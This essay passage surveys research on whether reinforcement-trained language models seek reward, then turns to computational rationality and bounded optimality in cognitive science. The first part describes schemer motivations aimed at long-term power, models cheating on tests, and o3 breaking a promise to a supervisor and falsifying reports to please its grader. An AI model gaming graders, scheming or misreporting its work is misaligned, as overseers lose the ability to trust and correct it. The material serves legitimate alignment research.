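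This reply is much weaker when the reward and the task differ, as they usually do to some extent. Suppose that in 5 per cent of tasks, the grader accepts only a particular wrong answer. An agent that looks for right answers gets an average reward of 0.95, while one that works out what the grader will accept gets 1. We can treat these two ways of thinking like the mouse's two turns. If the agent initially thinks about the grader in one attempt in a thousand, it takes about 20,000 average updates before it does so half the time. If it never thinks about the grader, training can't reinforce the habit. So the disagreement is largely about whether the agent thinks about the grader early enough and often enough.

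Turner's claim that trained policies generally don't pursue reward is plausible for a robot whose network starts out untrained. A language model, however, has already been trained on text about tests, grades and reward before its reinforcement learning begins. Turner acknowledges that starting from a pretrained language model changes the situation in ways he had not yet analysed.

Turner later added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy gradients, which adjust the policy directly without predicting what the environment will do. By contrast, an agent that predicts the reward of each possible plan and carries out the best one has predicted reward as its goal by design. *When is reward ever the optimization target* discusses how common such cases are, and cites an argument by the pseudonymous writer gwern that they include a broad range of algorithms.

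### Motivations that would earn the same reward

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, treat pursuing reward as one hypothesis among several. They describe an AI system's behaviour as the joint effect of many *cognitive patterns*, which are computations that influence its actions. Training gives more influence to the patterns whose actions earn reward. A *motivation* is a pattern that favours actions it expects to lead to a certain outcome. (They accept that this definition includes trivial goals.)

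Their example is a model that learns to write code. Its reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a *reward model*, a network that rates its work. A model with any of three kinds of motivation could earn the highest possible reward.

| Kind of motivation | Why it earns a high reward | What to expect after training |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker: wants reward, or influence over the finished model's behaviour | It aims directly at what training favours | Probably goes on doing what training would have favoured |
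| Schemer: wants something later, such as long-term power | High reward helps it to survive training and reach that goal | Tries to gain power |
| Kludge: a mixture of narrower drives, such as passing tests and pleasing the reward model | The drives together earn the full reward | Depends on the drives, and may be much the same as in training |

Wanting to write correct code isn't on this list if some of the tests are faulty, because a model that also passes the faulty tests gets more reward. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), a follow-up, emphasises that all the optimal motivations lead to the same behaviour in training but may lead to very different behaviour afterwards. For instance, we can't tell from seeing a model cheat on tests whether it wants reward in general or has only learned a few tricks.

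To choose between these motivations, Mallen and Shlegeris add considerations that work like prior probabilities. A single general motivation may take up less of the network than many special ones. There are many possible long-term goals, and nearly all of them would make a model a schemer. But narrow drives require less reasoning before each action. The model's behaviour before reinforcement learning also matters. Many current models probably finish training without trying certain ways of cheating that would have earned more reward, so they stay closer to their original behaviour than one would predict from the reward alone.

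Developers also test models after training and may not release them, so reward is only part of the selection criterion. In an "honest test", they credibly offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful. A model that wants reward should accept, even though the developers will then try to train this tendency out of it, while a model that wants influence after training should refuse.

Mallen and Shlegeris admit that their model will predict badly if the order of events in training has lasting effects. An AI caught cheating a few times early on may stop cheating and never discover a subtler method that would have worked. The follow-up adds that the original model leaves out reflection, which could be the main cause of a system's motivations.

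*Physics of RL* (2026) tries to quantify part of this. In its mathematical model, each attempt at a task uses either reasoning about reward or a skill specific to that environment. In a single environment, reasoning about reward can become dominant by being more successful from the start or by improving faster. Adding more kinds of environment helps it further if it transfers between them at least as well as the specific skills do. In simulations, the rarer this reasoning was at the start, the more environments it needed to become dominant, and the relation was nearly linear on a log-log plot. The model assumes that improving at the specific skills doesn't help an agent that reasons about reward, which the essay calls unrealistic. The essay suggests experiments to test these predictions but doesn't report any.

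### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The best evidence about trained language models so far comes from an experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards, using the same logic as the experiment with the mouse on the ice.

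The researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers. According to one copy's documents, OpenAI's automatic grader prefers double quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. The preferences have to conflict because a model that learned only that the grader likes double quotation marks might use them after inferring that everyone else likes them too. They also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, since a capable model might recognise this as a test.

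To check the method, they trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. The method generally identified whom each version was trying to please, except that the version trained to please users sided slightly with the grader in three of the four tests.

They then examined four stages of the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o3, in a run without safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then finds it can't complete its coding task without the tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

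| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference in log-odds between the two beliefs grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. A test in which the model could falsify a report showed a similar pattern. The model also sided with the grader more on coding style as training went on, averaged over 14 tests. Its choices changed much less in conflicts between users, the leadership and an invented European law, so it hadn't simply become more responsive to whatever its documents described. The trend was clear in two of the four main coding tests but weaker and more mixed in the other two, and the researchers don't know why.

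They also tested models that had learned to cheat on programming tests for reward. When gpt-oss-120b chose between two ways of building a list in code, beliefs about the grader shifted its choice by 33 percentage points on average in the ordinary version and 86 in the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, the shift increased less, from 2 points in the ordinary version to 15 in the cheating version.

These results are evidence against the view that reinforcement learning leaves a model with only habits and narrow drives that ignore the grader. They don't show that the training produces reward optimizers in Turner's sense. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values the grader's approval for its own sake or uses it to get something else. And a model that changes its quotation marks still completes its task, so it doesn't have to choose between the task and the reward.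 In one transcript that comes closer to Turner's definition, a user asked for an odd number, the model saw a note that the grader rewarded even ones, and it answered 4. But the researchers picked this example by hand, so it doesn't show how often models do this.

A commenter on *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, the researchers' summary of their study, quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which describes a more direct intervention. Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of being graded while it worked in some of its training environments. The model's reward fell, but the effects were mainly on habits of style and presentation, and Anthropic saw no egregious increase in misbehaviour. Beliefs about the grader seem to explain some, but not all, of what these models do.

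### Training with a penalty for change

Developers who train a language model by reinforcement learning often penalise it for moving too far from its *starting policy* $\pi_0$, the policy it had beforehand. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[r(a)]-\tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new policy from the old one. The best policy is

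$$\pi^*(a)=\frac{\pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\tau}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{a'}\pi_0(a')\,e^{r(a')/\tau}$$

To see why, we can substitute this formula into the objective, which becomes $\tau\ln Z-\tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The divergence is never negative and is 0 only when $\pi=\pi^*$.

Suppose a model chooses between two answers. It starts with a probability of 0.9 for an answer with reward 0 and 0.1 for an answer with reward 1. With $\tau=0.5$, the rewarded answer gets a weight of $0.1\times e^2\approx0.74$ and the other keeps its weight of 0.9, so the rewarded answer ends up with a probability of about 0.45. This is the best policy, with a score of 0.25 after subtracting the penalty. Always giving the rewarded answer would score −0.15, which is worse than the 0.1 from not changing at all.

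| Strength of the penalty, $\tau$ | Final probability of the rewarded answer |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.94 |

We need the reward, the starting policy and $\tau$ to predict that the model gives the rewarded answer 45 per cent of the time. From the reward alone we would predict that it always does, and from the starting policy alone that it does so 10 per cent of the time. In log-odds, the starting policy contributes −2.2 and the reward adds 2, giving −0.2. The reward explains the shift, and the starting policy's action probabilities explain the rest. An answer with a starting probability of 0 would stay at 0 however large its reward.

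The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the starting policy as the prior and $e^{r/\tau}$ as the strength of the evidence. *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates* (Ortega, 2026) studies when the update is literally a response to information. In such cases the change in behaviour determines relative rewards but not absolute ones. In the example, adding 5 to both rewards multiplies both weights by the same number and leaves the probabilities unchanged. If we know both policies and $\tau$, we can recover the difference in reward by multiplying the change in log-odds by $\tau$, which gives $2\times0.5=1$.

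The soft-optimal policy used to compute MEG is a special case of this formula, in which the starting policy makes all actions equally likely and $\beta=1/\tau$. The rewarded answer would reach 88 per cent from that starting policy. An observer who didn't know this model's starting policy might try to infer its goal by assuming a soft-optimal policy. The observer would see the model give the rewarded answer 45 per cent of the time and conclude that it slightly preferred the other one.

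## How computational rationality derives behaviour from goals and limits

A goal and an error rate can describe how often an agent errs, but real agents make some mistakes far more often than others. Suppose a mouse hears a rustle in the grass. One rustle in ten comes from a cat and the rest come from the wind. The mouse loses 1 unit of utility if it runs from the wind and 90 if it stays when there is a cat. It runs from 98 per cent of the cats, but also from 56 per cent of the gusts. A planner with a single error rate can't produce these figures, because the mouse errs 2 per cent of the time with cats and 56 per cent with wind. The soft-optimal planner can't either. Staying is the better action when the noise is only the wind, so this planner predicts that the mouse will run from the wind at most half the time, however irrational we assume the mouse to be.

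The mistakes make sense if the mouse's hearing is poor. Suppose each rustle produces a signal in its ear that averages 0 for the wind and 2 for a cat, and varies around both averages with a standard deviation of 1. All the mouse can do is run whenever the signal is above some threshold $c$. Its average loss per rustle is then

$$0.9\,P(\text{signal}>c\mid\text{wind})+0.1\times 90\,P(\text{signal}\le c\mid\text{cat})$$

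The table shows the threshold that makes this loss as small as possible, and what happens if cats are less dangerous.

| Cost of staying near a cat | Best threshold | Runs from the wind | Runs from cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 16% | 84% |
| 90 | −0.15 | 56% | 98% |

We can therefore derive the 56 per cent without watching the mouse, if we know how noisy its hearing is, how common cats are and how much harm they do. Psychologists have made calculations like this since the 1950s in *signal detection theory*, which separates what an observer can detect from what the observer stands to gain or lose. Computational rationality extends the method from a single threshold to any program an agent could run.

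### From Simon to bounded optimality

The perfectly rational agent of economic theory knows all its options, foresees their consequences and can solve any optimisation problem that results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes the statistician Leonard Savage's example of how demanding this is. A perfectly rational agent betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit first, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

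In 1955 the economist Herbert Simon called for a theory of rational choice that fits the information and computing power that organisms actually have. He is best known for *satisficing*, or searching until you find an option that is good enough. But he also suggested that part of what we call the environment might lie "within the skin of the biological organism". On this view, we can keep the optimisation problem and count the agent's slow or forgetful brain among the circumstances it has to cope with. Lewis, Howes and Singh (2014), in *Computational Rationality*, take up this suggestion but avoid Simon's term, bounded rationality, because people have come to associate it with rejecting optimisation.

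In 1990 the psychologist John Anderson proposed a different approach, *rational analysis*. He assumed that evolution had fitted the mind closely to its environment, so we could predict a person's behaviour from their goals and surroundings while saying little about the brain. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science names memory and categorisation as his two most developed applications. The longer it has been since we last needed a piece of information, the less likely we are to need it now. Anderson and his colleagues found that our memory of it fades at about the same rate as this likelihood, and argued that forgetting is therefore a sensible response to the world and not simply a defect.

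Howes, Lewis and Vera (2009), in *Rational Adaptation Under Task and Processing Constraints*, explain one attraction of rational analysis. Very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, so it is hard to infer the mechanism from behaviour alone, whereas anyone can measure how often a given fact is needed. Simon objected in 1992 that the interesting part of studying an adaptive system is finding out what keeps it from the optimum. Anderson's original method included a step for the agent's computational limits, but later rational analyses mostly left those limits out.

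An exact definition of the best that a limited agent can do was still missing. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) supplied one for artificial intelligence, where designers had run into the same difficulty. A chess program that searched every continuation to the end of the game would eventually find the right move, but it might take $10^{50}$ times too long and would lose on time. Designers could instead require the program to choose the best sequence of computations before each move, but this is often even harder, because choosing what to compute also takes time.

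Russell and Subramanian proposed optimising the program rather than each individual move. An agent is *bounded optimal* if no other program that its machine can run would do better on average in its environment. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs, and under tournament rules at least one of them must have the highest expected score. Russell and Subramanian admit that they don't know which one, but a bounded optimal program exists for that computer, whereas no program for it can play every move perfectly and on time.

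Which program is best depends on the machine, as one of their examples shows. An agent has three rules for choosing an action, and the better rules take longer to run. The deadline for acting is equally likely to come at any moment in the next 10 seconds, and the agent gets nothing if its rule hasn't finished by then. The 5-second rule finishes in time with probability one half, so its value is half its quality. The last column shows the results for a machine twice as fast.

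| Quality of the rule's action | Running time | Value | Value on a machine twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 seconds | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 5 seconds | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 0.7 | 7 seconds | 0.21 | 0.455 |

The slower machine should use the 5-second rule and the faster one the best rule, although both have the same goal and deadline. An agent can also run several rules in sequence and act on the best one that has finished. That doesn't help here, but it did in a simulated mail-sorting machine, where the rules were neural networks that read postcodes and the deadline was the arrival of the next letter. At six letters a minute, the best sequence of networks did about 7 per cent better than the best single network, with no extra computing power.

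### The optimal program problem

Lewis and colleagues turned this standard for designing machines into a method for explaining people and animals. The theorist begins by specifying three things:

- The *bounded machine* $M$ has a set of observations it can receive, a set of actions it can take and a set of programs $\mathcal P_M$ that it can run. Its limits include noise, delays and a small memory.
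- The *adaptation environment* is the environment, or the range of environments, that shaped the agent. We can write it as a probability distribution $D$ over environments $\mu$.
- The utility function $U$ scores whole histories.

Together these define an *optimal program problem*, and the solution is the program with the highest expected utility:

$$P^*=\arg\max_{P\in\mathcal P_M}\ \mathbb{E}_{\mu\sim D}\ \mathbb{E}_{h\sim(M,P,\mu)}\big[U(h)\big]$$

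The inner average is over the histories $h$ that may occur when the machine runs program $P$ in environment $\mu$, since noise and chance make each run different. The outer average is over the environments that shaped the agent. For the mouse in the grass, each program is a threshold, and $P^*$ is the threshold of −0.15.

To get from the program to behaviour, we need two more steps:

$$P^*\ \xrightarrow{\ \text{run on } M\ }\ \text{policy}\ \xrightarrow{\ \text{in the evaluation environment}\ }\ \text{behaviour}$$

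Running the program on the machine determines a policy. For example, the mouse's threshold and noisy ear together give it a 0.56 probability of running from the wind. We then put this policy into the *evaluation environment*, where we want to explain what the agent does, and get histories that we can compare with observations. A bounded machine can carry out only some of the policies that we can write down. No threshold, for instance, makes this mouse run from every cat and never from the wind. The policy can depend on everything that has happened so far, so the definition also covers agents that learn.

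In the earlier formula, a planner turned a goal and an environment into a policy. Here the theorist replaces the planner with the best program for a given machine. We can often study the machine separately, for example by measuring how long an eye movement takes. This gives us some evidence about the planner that behaviour alone can't provide.

The theorist does the optimising in the equation, not the agent. Natural selection, learning or imitation may have given the mouse its threshold, and the mouse only has to compare a signal with it. Lewis and colleagues therefore distinguish the computation needed to find the best program, which the theorist does, from the computation needed to run it, which the agent does. The theorist can use any method to find the program. In one study, they tried every combination of two thresholds on a grid. According to the University of Michigan's *computational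 rationality and bounded optimality*, the group's more recent models use reinforcement learning.

An optimal program can also choose actions that are far from optimal. When the mouse runs from a gust of wind, it would have done better to stay put. But a mouse with a higher threshold would ignore more cats as well as more gusts, and it would lose more on average. We can't call a single run optimal or a blunder without considering which other programs the mouse could have had.

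Finally, we must not use the behaviour we want to explain to choose the program. If we had watched the mouse first and then picked the threshold that gives 56 per cent, we would have described its behaviour without explaining it. Howes, Lewis and Vera complain that researchers who model the mind often do something similar. They guess which strategy people use, adjust it until the model fits, and then count the fit as evidence for their theory of the brain. In computational rationality, researchers select the strategy by its utility alone. They may still use data to set the machine's parameters, as long as they calibrate the parameters on one part of the data and predict the rest.

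This method assumes that people run the best program they can, and never tests that assumption by itself. Howes, Lewis and Singh (2014), in *Utility Maximization and Bounds on Human Information Processing*, treat a failed prediction as a reason to revise the account of the agent's limits, experience or utility. In an example they give, Holmes and Cohen derived the best trade-off between speed and accuracy for people making a series of two-way choices. People did worse than this, so Holmes and Cohen revised their account to include people's inaccurate judgment of time. An agent that can't measure its rate of reward well will tend to spend too long on each choice. Holmes and Cohen also suggested that the small gain from fine-tuning a strategy may not be worth the effort.

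### Four kinds of explanation

The theorist can include the machine's limits or leave them out, and can make the adaptation environment the same as the evaluation environment or different. These two choices give four kinds of explanation.

| | Adapted to the environment where we observe it | Adapted to a different environment |
|---|---|---|
| No limits on the machine | Optimality | Ecological optimality |
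| Limits on the machine | Bounded optimality | Ecological-bounded optimality |

Suppose we bring the mouse into a laboratory where there are no cats and play it recordings of the wind. It still runs 56 per cent of the time. We can predict this only if we include both its noisy hearing and its past in the field. An optimality explanation includes neither, so it wrongly predicts that the mouse never runs. Adding only the noisy hearing leaves that prediction unchanged, because the best threshold in a world without cats is too high for the mouse ever to run. So does adding only its past in the field, because a mouse with perfect hearing would recognise the wind.

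Lewis and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison. If a simple optimality explanation fits the behaviour, the behaviour gives no evidence of limits. They regard such an explanation as the most powerful because it needs the fewest assumptions. If it doesn't fit the behaviour but adding a limit makes it fit, that is some evidence for the limit. The evidence is never conclusive, because a different limit might have worked as well.

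They illustrate the method with three studies of human behaviour, each of which uses a different kind of explanation.

### Giving two responses in order

People take longer over a task if they have just started another one. In a typical experiment, a person hears a tone and names its pitch, and sees a pattern and presses the right button for it. When the pattern appears soon after the tone, the person takes longer to press the button. Many psychologists see this as evidence that the mind has a bottleneck and can select only one response at a time. Others think people can select both responses at once but delay the button press as a strategy, because the experimenter wants the answers in a certain order.

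Howes, Lewis and Vera addressed this by deriving the best strategy for each kind of mind. They used simplified versions of two general computer models of human thought, ACT-R and EPIC. The serial machine, based on ACT-R, can't start selecting the button until it has finished selecting the spoken answer. The parallel machine, based on EPIC, can make both selections at the same time. The two machines are otherwise alike. Each step takes a random amount of time, so the answers may come out in the wrong order. A program can delay the button press, but it has to set the length of the delay before the spoken task is complete, so the order may still be wrong.

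The utility function came from a 1999 experiment in which Schumacher and colleagues paid people for fast responses and deducted points when the button press came first. Suppose, as an invented example, that the program loses 0.1 points for each millisecond between the two answers and 100 points for giving them in the wrong order. If the gap varies with a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds, the program should aim for a gap of 102 milliseconds, and about 2 per cent of trials will be wrong. If the standard deviation is 100 milliseconds, it should aim for 166, and about 5 per cent will be wrong. Someone whose timing varies more should therefore leave a longer gap, but will still make more mistakes.

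Participants had thousands of trials to adapt to the points, so Howes, Lewis and Vera used the experiment itself as the adaptation environment. This makes their explanation a bounded-optimality one. They compared the predicted and observed times of the second response using $R^2$, which measures how much of the variation in the data a prediction accounts for. Across four experiments, the mean $R^2$ was 89, 84, 77 and 85 per cent.

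The best programs for both machines responded more slowly when the tasks came close together. The parallel machine has no bottleneck, but it also has to avoid reversals. So the slowing alone doesn't show that people have a bottleneck, although psychologists had often treated it as the sign of one. The study does favour a bottleneck, because the serial machine's predictions were significantly closer to the observed times.

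In one of the experiments, people differed enough from one another to allow a further test. Howes, Lewis and Vera calibrated a separate machine for each person, using data other than the times they wanted to predict, and then derived the best program for each machine. The programs' predictions accounted for a significant part of the differences between people. This is stronger evidence of adaptation than a good fit to the average, because a single strategy that everyone had learned from the instructions would not vary with each person's timing.

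### Reading for points

Lewis, Shvartsman and Singh (2013), in *The Adaptive Nature of Eye Movements in Linguistic Tasks*, tested whether changing people's goals alters even the smallest details of their behaviour. They showed people rows of six four-letter strings, such as "lead hilt robe helm guru east". Half of the rows contained one string that wasn't a word. People pressed a button to say whether all the strings were words, and earned points worth cash. There were three payoff schemes.

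| | Accuracy | Balanced | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points for a wrong answer | −150 | −50 | −25 |
| Points for each second under five | 8 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Seconds of bonus that one mistake cancels | 18.8 | 7.5 | 4.4 |

The points depended only on the button press. A person could look at the strings for as long or as briefly as they liked.

The machine in the model looks at one string at a time and receives a noisy sample of it every 10 milliseconds. After each sample, it uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that this string is a word and the probability that the whole row consists of words. A program has one threshold for how certain the estimate for a string must be before the machine moves on to the next, and another for how certain the estimate for the row must be before the machine presses a button.

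The machine's other limits are its delays. Information takes about 50 milliseconds to get from the eye to the brain, and an eye movement takes about 125 milliseconds to prepare and 40 to carry out. While the machine prepares an eye movement, about a dozen more samples arrive, but they come too late to change the movement. An ideal machine could use everything it had seen up to the moment its eyes moved.

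For each payoff, the researchers simulated the machine with many pairs of thresholds and chose the pair that earned the most. Both thresholds were higher when the payoff emphasised accuracy, so the model looked at each string for longer. People also looked at single strings for reliably longer with the accuracy payoff than with the speed payoff, even though they were not paid for moving their eyes in any particular way.

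This explanation is ecological-bounded because it also depends on people's experience of English. The model's adaptation environment has the same structure as the experiment, but words appear in it as often as they do in large collections of text. The model therefore gives common words a higher starting probability and needs fewer samples before it moves on. People also looked at common words more briefly. The model predicts that this difference should disappear under enough pressure for speed, because the model would start preparing to move its eyes before receiving any samples.

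To test whether the delays matter, the researchers removed them and derived the best thresholds again. The machine with all the delays fitted people's viewing times best, and the one with none fitted them worst. This held even when the researchers gave each machine the noise level that suited it best.

But the noise level is a weak point in this study because it is the one parameter the researchers couldn't fix in advance. They set it to match the average viewing times under the three payoffs, so the model's success in predicting those averages is partly a result of the fitting. However, they used a single noise level for all three payoffs, and at each noise level they chose the thresholds that earned the most points, not the ones that best matched people's behaviour. The other measures, such as the effect of common words, are better tests because the researchers didn't use them to set the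 noise.

### Four cards

The last study reinterprets a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a digit on the other, and the visible sides are A, K, 7 and 2. You have to choose which cards to turn over to check the rule "If there is an A on one side, there is a 7 on the other." The right answer is the A and the 2, because only a card with an A and a digit other than 7 can break the rule. Johnson-Laird and Wason reported in 1970 that only 4 per cent of people chose these two cards, while 46 per cent chose the A and the 7, and 33 per cent chose the A alone.

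In 1994 Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argued that people treat the cards like an everyday question about causes. Suppose you want to know whether a certain berry gives people a rash. One person in ten eats the berry and one in ten has a rash. If the berry always causes a rash and nothing else does, everyone with a rash has eaten it. If the berry is harmless, only a tenth of them have eaten it. Asking someone with a rash whether they ate the berry is therefore very informative. Someone without a rash has probably not eaten it in either case, so asking them tells you little.

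We can measure the difference in bits. If you start with even odds between the two possibilities, asking a person with a rash gives 0.76 bits on average, and asking a person without one gives 0.05. The order reverses if the berry and the rash are both common. When six people in ten have the berry and six in ten have the rash, asking a person with a rash gives 0.24 bits, and asking a person without one gives 0.40.

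A person with a rash corresponds to the card with the 7, and a person without one to the card with the 2. Lewis and colleagues restated Oaksford and Chater's theory as an optimal program problem and calculated the expected utility of each selection. They considered environments where each property has a probability of 0.1 or 0.6. One utility function rewards information about the rule in general, and the other gives up to 100 points for correctly verifying the rule for the four cards on the table.

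| Goal and adaptation environment | A and 7 | A and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Information, rare properties | 36.43 | 30.29 |
| Information, common properties | 46.34 | 86.31 |
| Verification, rare properties | 99 | 100 |
| Verification, common properties | 76 | 100 |

The most popular answer is best only for someone who wants information and has adapted to a world where the properties are rare. On this account, people who choose the A and the 7 are using a program that works well in ordinary life but gives the wrong answer here, rather than failing at logic.

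This example of ecological optimality is the least convincing of the three studies. It predicts that everyone will choose the A and the 7, but fewer than half of people do. Lewis and colleagues suggest that some people may be trying to verify the rule, and that those who choose only the A may be saving time, but they don't work out these predictions in detail. Psychologists also knew the typical answer long before Oaksford and Chater proposed the goal and environment that explain it. The theorists didn't use the data to select the program, but they had seen the data when they decided what to put into the equation.

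The model also places no limits on the machine. Lewis and colleagues include it to show how much the adaptation environment can explain alone. They reserve the term computational rationality for explanations that depend partly on the machine's limits.

### Marr's levels

Most psychologists who ask what the mind is for have kept that question separate from how the brain works. The neuroscientist David Marr gave this separation its best-known form in his book *Vision* (1982), which distinguished three levels for describing a system that processes information. At the *computational level*, we state what function the system computes and why. In vision, for example, the function might take the image on the retina and return a description of the visible surfaces. At the *algorithmic level*, we describe the steps that compute the function. At the *implementation level*, we describe the physical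 parts that carry out those steps. Marr advised researchers to settle what the function is before asking how the brain computes it.

Lewis and colleagues also work from the top down, but they start from a utility function and derive the function that maps inputs to outputs instead of assuming it. For the mouse in the grass, we start from what it gains and loses and what its ears can do, and derive a function that maps the strength of a signal to running or staying. In the same step, we derive the threshold the mouse uses to compute this function. Frequent false alarms are part of the function. Someone following Marr's advice might instead begin by supposing that the mouse computes whether there is a cat, and its many runs from the wind would then look like the failures of a poor mechanism.

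The same difference separates computational rationality from the approach of Allen Newell, who worked with Simon. In 1982 Newell described a *knowledge level*, at which an agent takes the best action for its goals given what it knows. The mechanisms below this level only approximate that choice and don't affect which action counts as best, whereas for Lewis and colleagues the mechanisms help determine which action is best. For example, Russell and Subramanian's agent with three rules had the same goal, knowledge and deadline on both machines, but it should use the 5-second rule on one and the 7-second rule on the other.

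Lewis and colleagues also compare their approach with the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance. A speaker's *competence* is their knowledge of the language, and their *performance* is what they manage to say or understand on a given occasion. English grammar allows us to put clauses inside clauses without end, but we lose track after two or three because our memory is limited. In computational rationality, the program corresponds to competence, and we can ask what the same program would do on a machine with more memory. Linguists usually infer the grammar from what speakers accept, whereas Lewis and colleagues derive the program from the utility function, the environment and the machine, so the limits that interfere with performance also help determine competence.

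## Objections to computational rationality and its use on neural networks

We derived how often the mouse in the grass runs from the wind by assuming that cats cause one rustle in ten and that the mouse loses 90 units of utility by staying near a cat. If cats caused half of all rustles and the mouse lost only 10 units by staying near one, we would derive the same behaviour. For a mouse with this hearing, the best threshold depends only on the odds of a cat multiplied by the utility lost by staying near one, which is 10 in both cases.

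If we can also adjust what we assume about the mouse's hearing, we can explain almost anything it does. Running from 60 per cent of cats and 30 per cent of gusts, for example, is optimal if the signal for a cat averages 0.78 instead of 2 and the penalty for staying near a cat is 8.1. We can find such values for any other pair of percentages between 0 and 100, as long as the mouse runs from cats more often than from gusts.

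According to Howes and colleagues, the psychologists Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis similarly objected in 2012 that theorists who use optimality models choose prior beliefs and utility functions arbitrarily. Dobromir Rahnev gives an example in a commentary published with *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020). When people make decisions, they tend to make too little use of probabilities they have been told. They may have a distorted sense of the probabilities and decide optimally given that distortion, or they may have a more accurate sense of them and decide badly. A researcher who can choose the distortion freely can always defend the first explanation.

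One answer is to measure the limits separately. We could test the mouse's hearing by giving it food for telling two recordings apart. If its hearing is as good as we first assumed, a mouse that runs from 30 per cent of gusts should run from 93 per cent of cats, however much harm a cat would do it. A mouse that ran from only 60 per cent of cats would then count against the theory. We can also drop each assumption in turn and see whether the fit gets worse, as it did when researchers removed the delays from the model of eye movements.

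*Modeling individual and item differences in atypicality inferences with ACT-R* (2026) models what listeners infer when someone mentions the obvious. If a friend remarks that Mary paid at the till, for example, you may infer that she usually doesn't. The researchers varied two candidate limits, the model's persistence and the strength of its negative feedback, because earlier work had linked both to scores on a test of visual puzzles, and these scores correlate with performance on such inferences. They ran 2,000 simulations covering 400 combinations of the two settings. These simulations show what a limit would do if someone had it, but to explain a particular person's inferences, we would also need to measure that person's persistence in some other way.

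Rahnev thinks we can never fully test whether people are rational, because we would have to describe every environment that shaped them and their ancestors. Lieder and Griffiths agree that their method can't prove that people are rational and say they use optimality only to search for possible mechanisms. Rahnev accepts that use. Most adults would sprint 60 metres and jog 1,000, so they adapt to their limits, even if few jog at the best possible pace. Colombo (2020), in *Resource-rationality as a normative standard of human rationality*, also finds the method convincing, but is not convinced that it sets a standard for how people ought to think.

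### Charging for computation

In computational rationality, the machine's limits determine which programs it can run. Resource-rational analysis also charges for running them. Lieder and Griffiths define the best *heuristic*, or mental shortcut, as

$$h^*=\arg\max_{h\in H_B}\ \mathbb{E}\big[u(\text{result})\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\text{cost}(t_h,\rho,\lambda)\big]$$

Here $H_B$ is the set of heuristics the brain can run, $t_h$ is the time a heuristic takes, $\rho$ is the amount of mental resources it occupies, and $\lambda$ is the value of those resources per unit of time, measured by what else the person could have done with the same time and attention.

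Lieder, in *Précis of Beyond Bounded Rationality*, uses this idea to explain *anchoring*, the tendency to give estimates that are too close to a number we have just had in mind. As a simplified example, suppose you start 32 units from the right answer and halve your error with each adjustment. You lose 1 point for each unit of error that remains and 3 points for the effort of each adjustment. The first three adjustments reduce the penalty for error by 16, 8 and 4 points, but a fourth would reduce it by only 2, so you should stop 4 units from the right answer, on the side you started from. The model predicts that anchoring increases with the penalty for time and decreases with the penalty for error. Lieder and his co-workers confirmed both predictions in two experiments.

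Someone who can't make more than three adjustments would also stop with an error of 4. To tell the two people apart, we can double the penalty for errors. The person who is penalized for each adjustment should now make a fourth, while the person with the fixed limit still stops after three. In another commentary on Lieder and Griffiths, Wei Ji Ma and Michael Woodford point out that limits and penalties lead to different predictions when the environment changes, and that published models vary in which they use.

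Resource-rational analysis can also explain why we think so much about unlikely disasters. Suppose crossing a road has a one in 1,000 chance of costing you 1,000 units of utility, and otherwise gains you 1. If you can imagine only a few outcomes before deciding, you might never imagine the accident. Lieder shows that the best way to use a limited number of mental simulations is to imagine outcome $o$ with probability

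$$q(o)\propto p(o)\,|u(o)-\bar u|$$

where $\bar u$ is the average utility of past events. If this average is 0, you should imagine the accident about half the time, and then correct for having exaggerated it. With so few simulations, the correction is incomplete, and some bias remains. In line with this, people overestimated the frequency of events more when the events were more extreme.

### Where the utility function comes from

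Richard Lewis and Andrew Howes, who helped develop computational rationality, question whether a separate penalty for computation is always necessary. In their commentary on Lieder and Griffiths, they note that a slow program already gets less utility if time matters. A separate penalty does matter if two programs take equally long but one requires more effort. However, it also gives the theorist another quantity to adjust, which Lewis and Howes warn could cancel some of the method's benefits.

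They call for a theory of which utility functions people have, and admit that their earlier work did not address this question clearly enough. Lieder and Griffiths strongly agree. Researchers can partly avoid the problem in a laboratory by paying people for particular results, as they did in the experiment on eye movements, but it is much harder to avoid elsewhere. Another commentator, Katherine Peil Kauffman, asks what utility function parents are maximising when they refuse to vaccinate their children and won't accept scientific evidence. Supposing that these parents want to avoid fear or keep their friends' approval doesn't explain their behaviour if we chose that goal because it fits.

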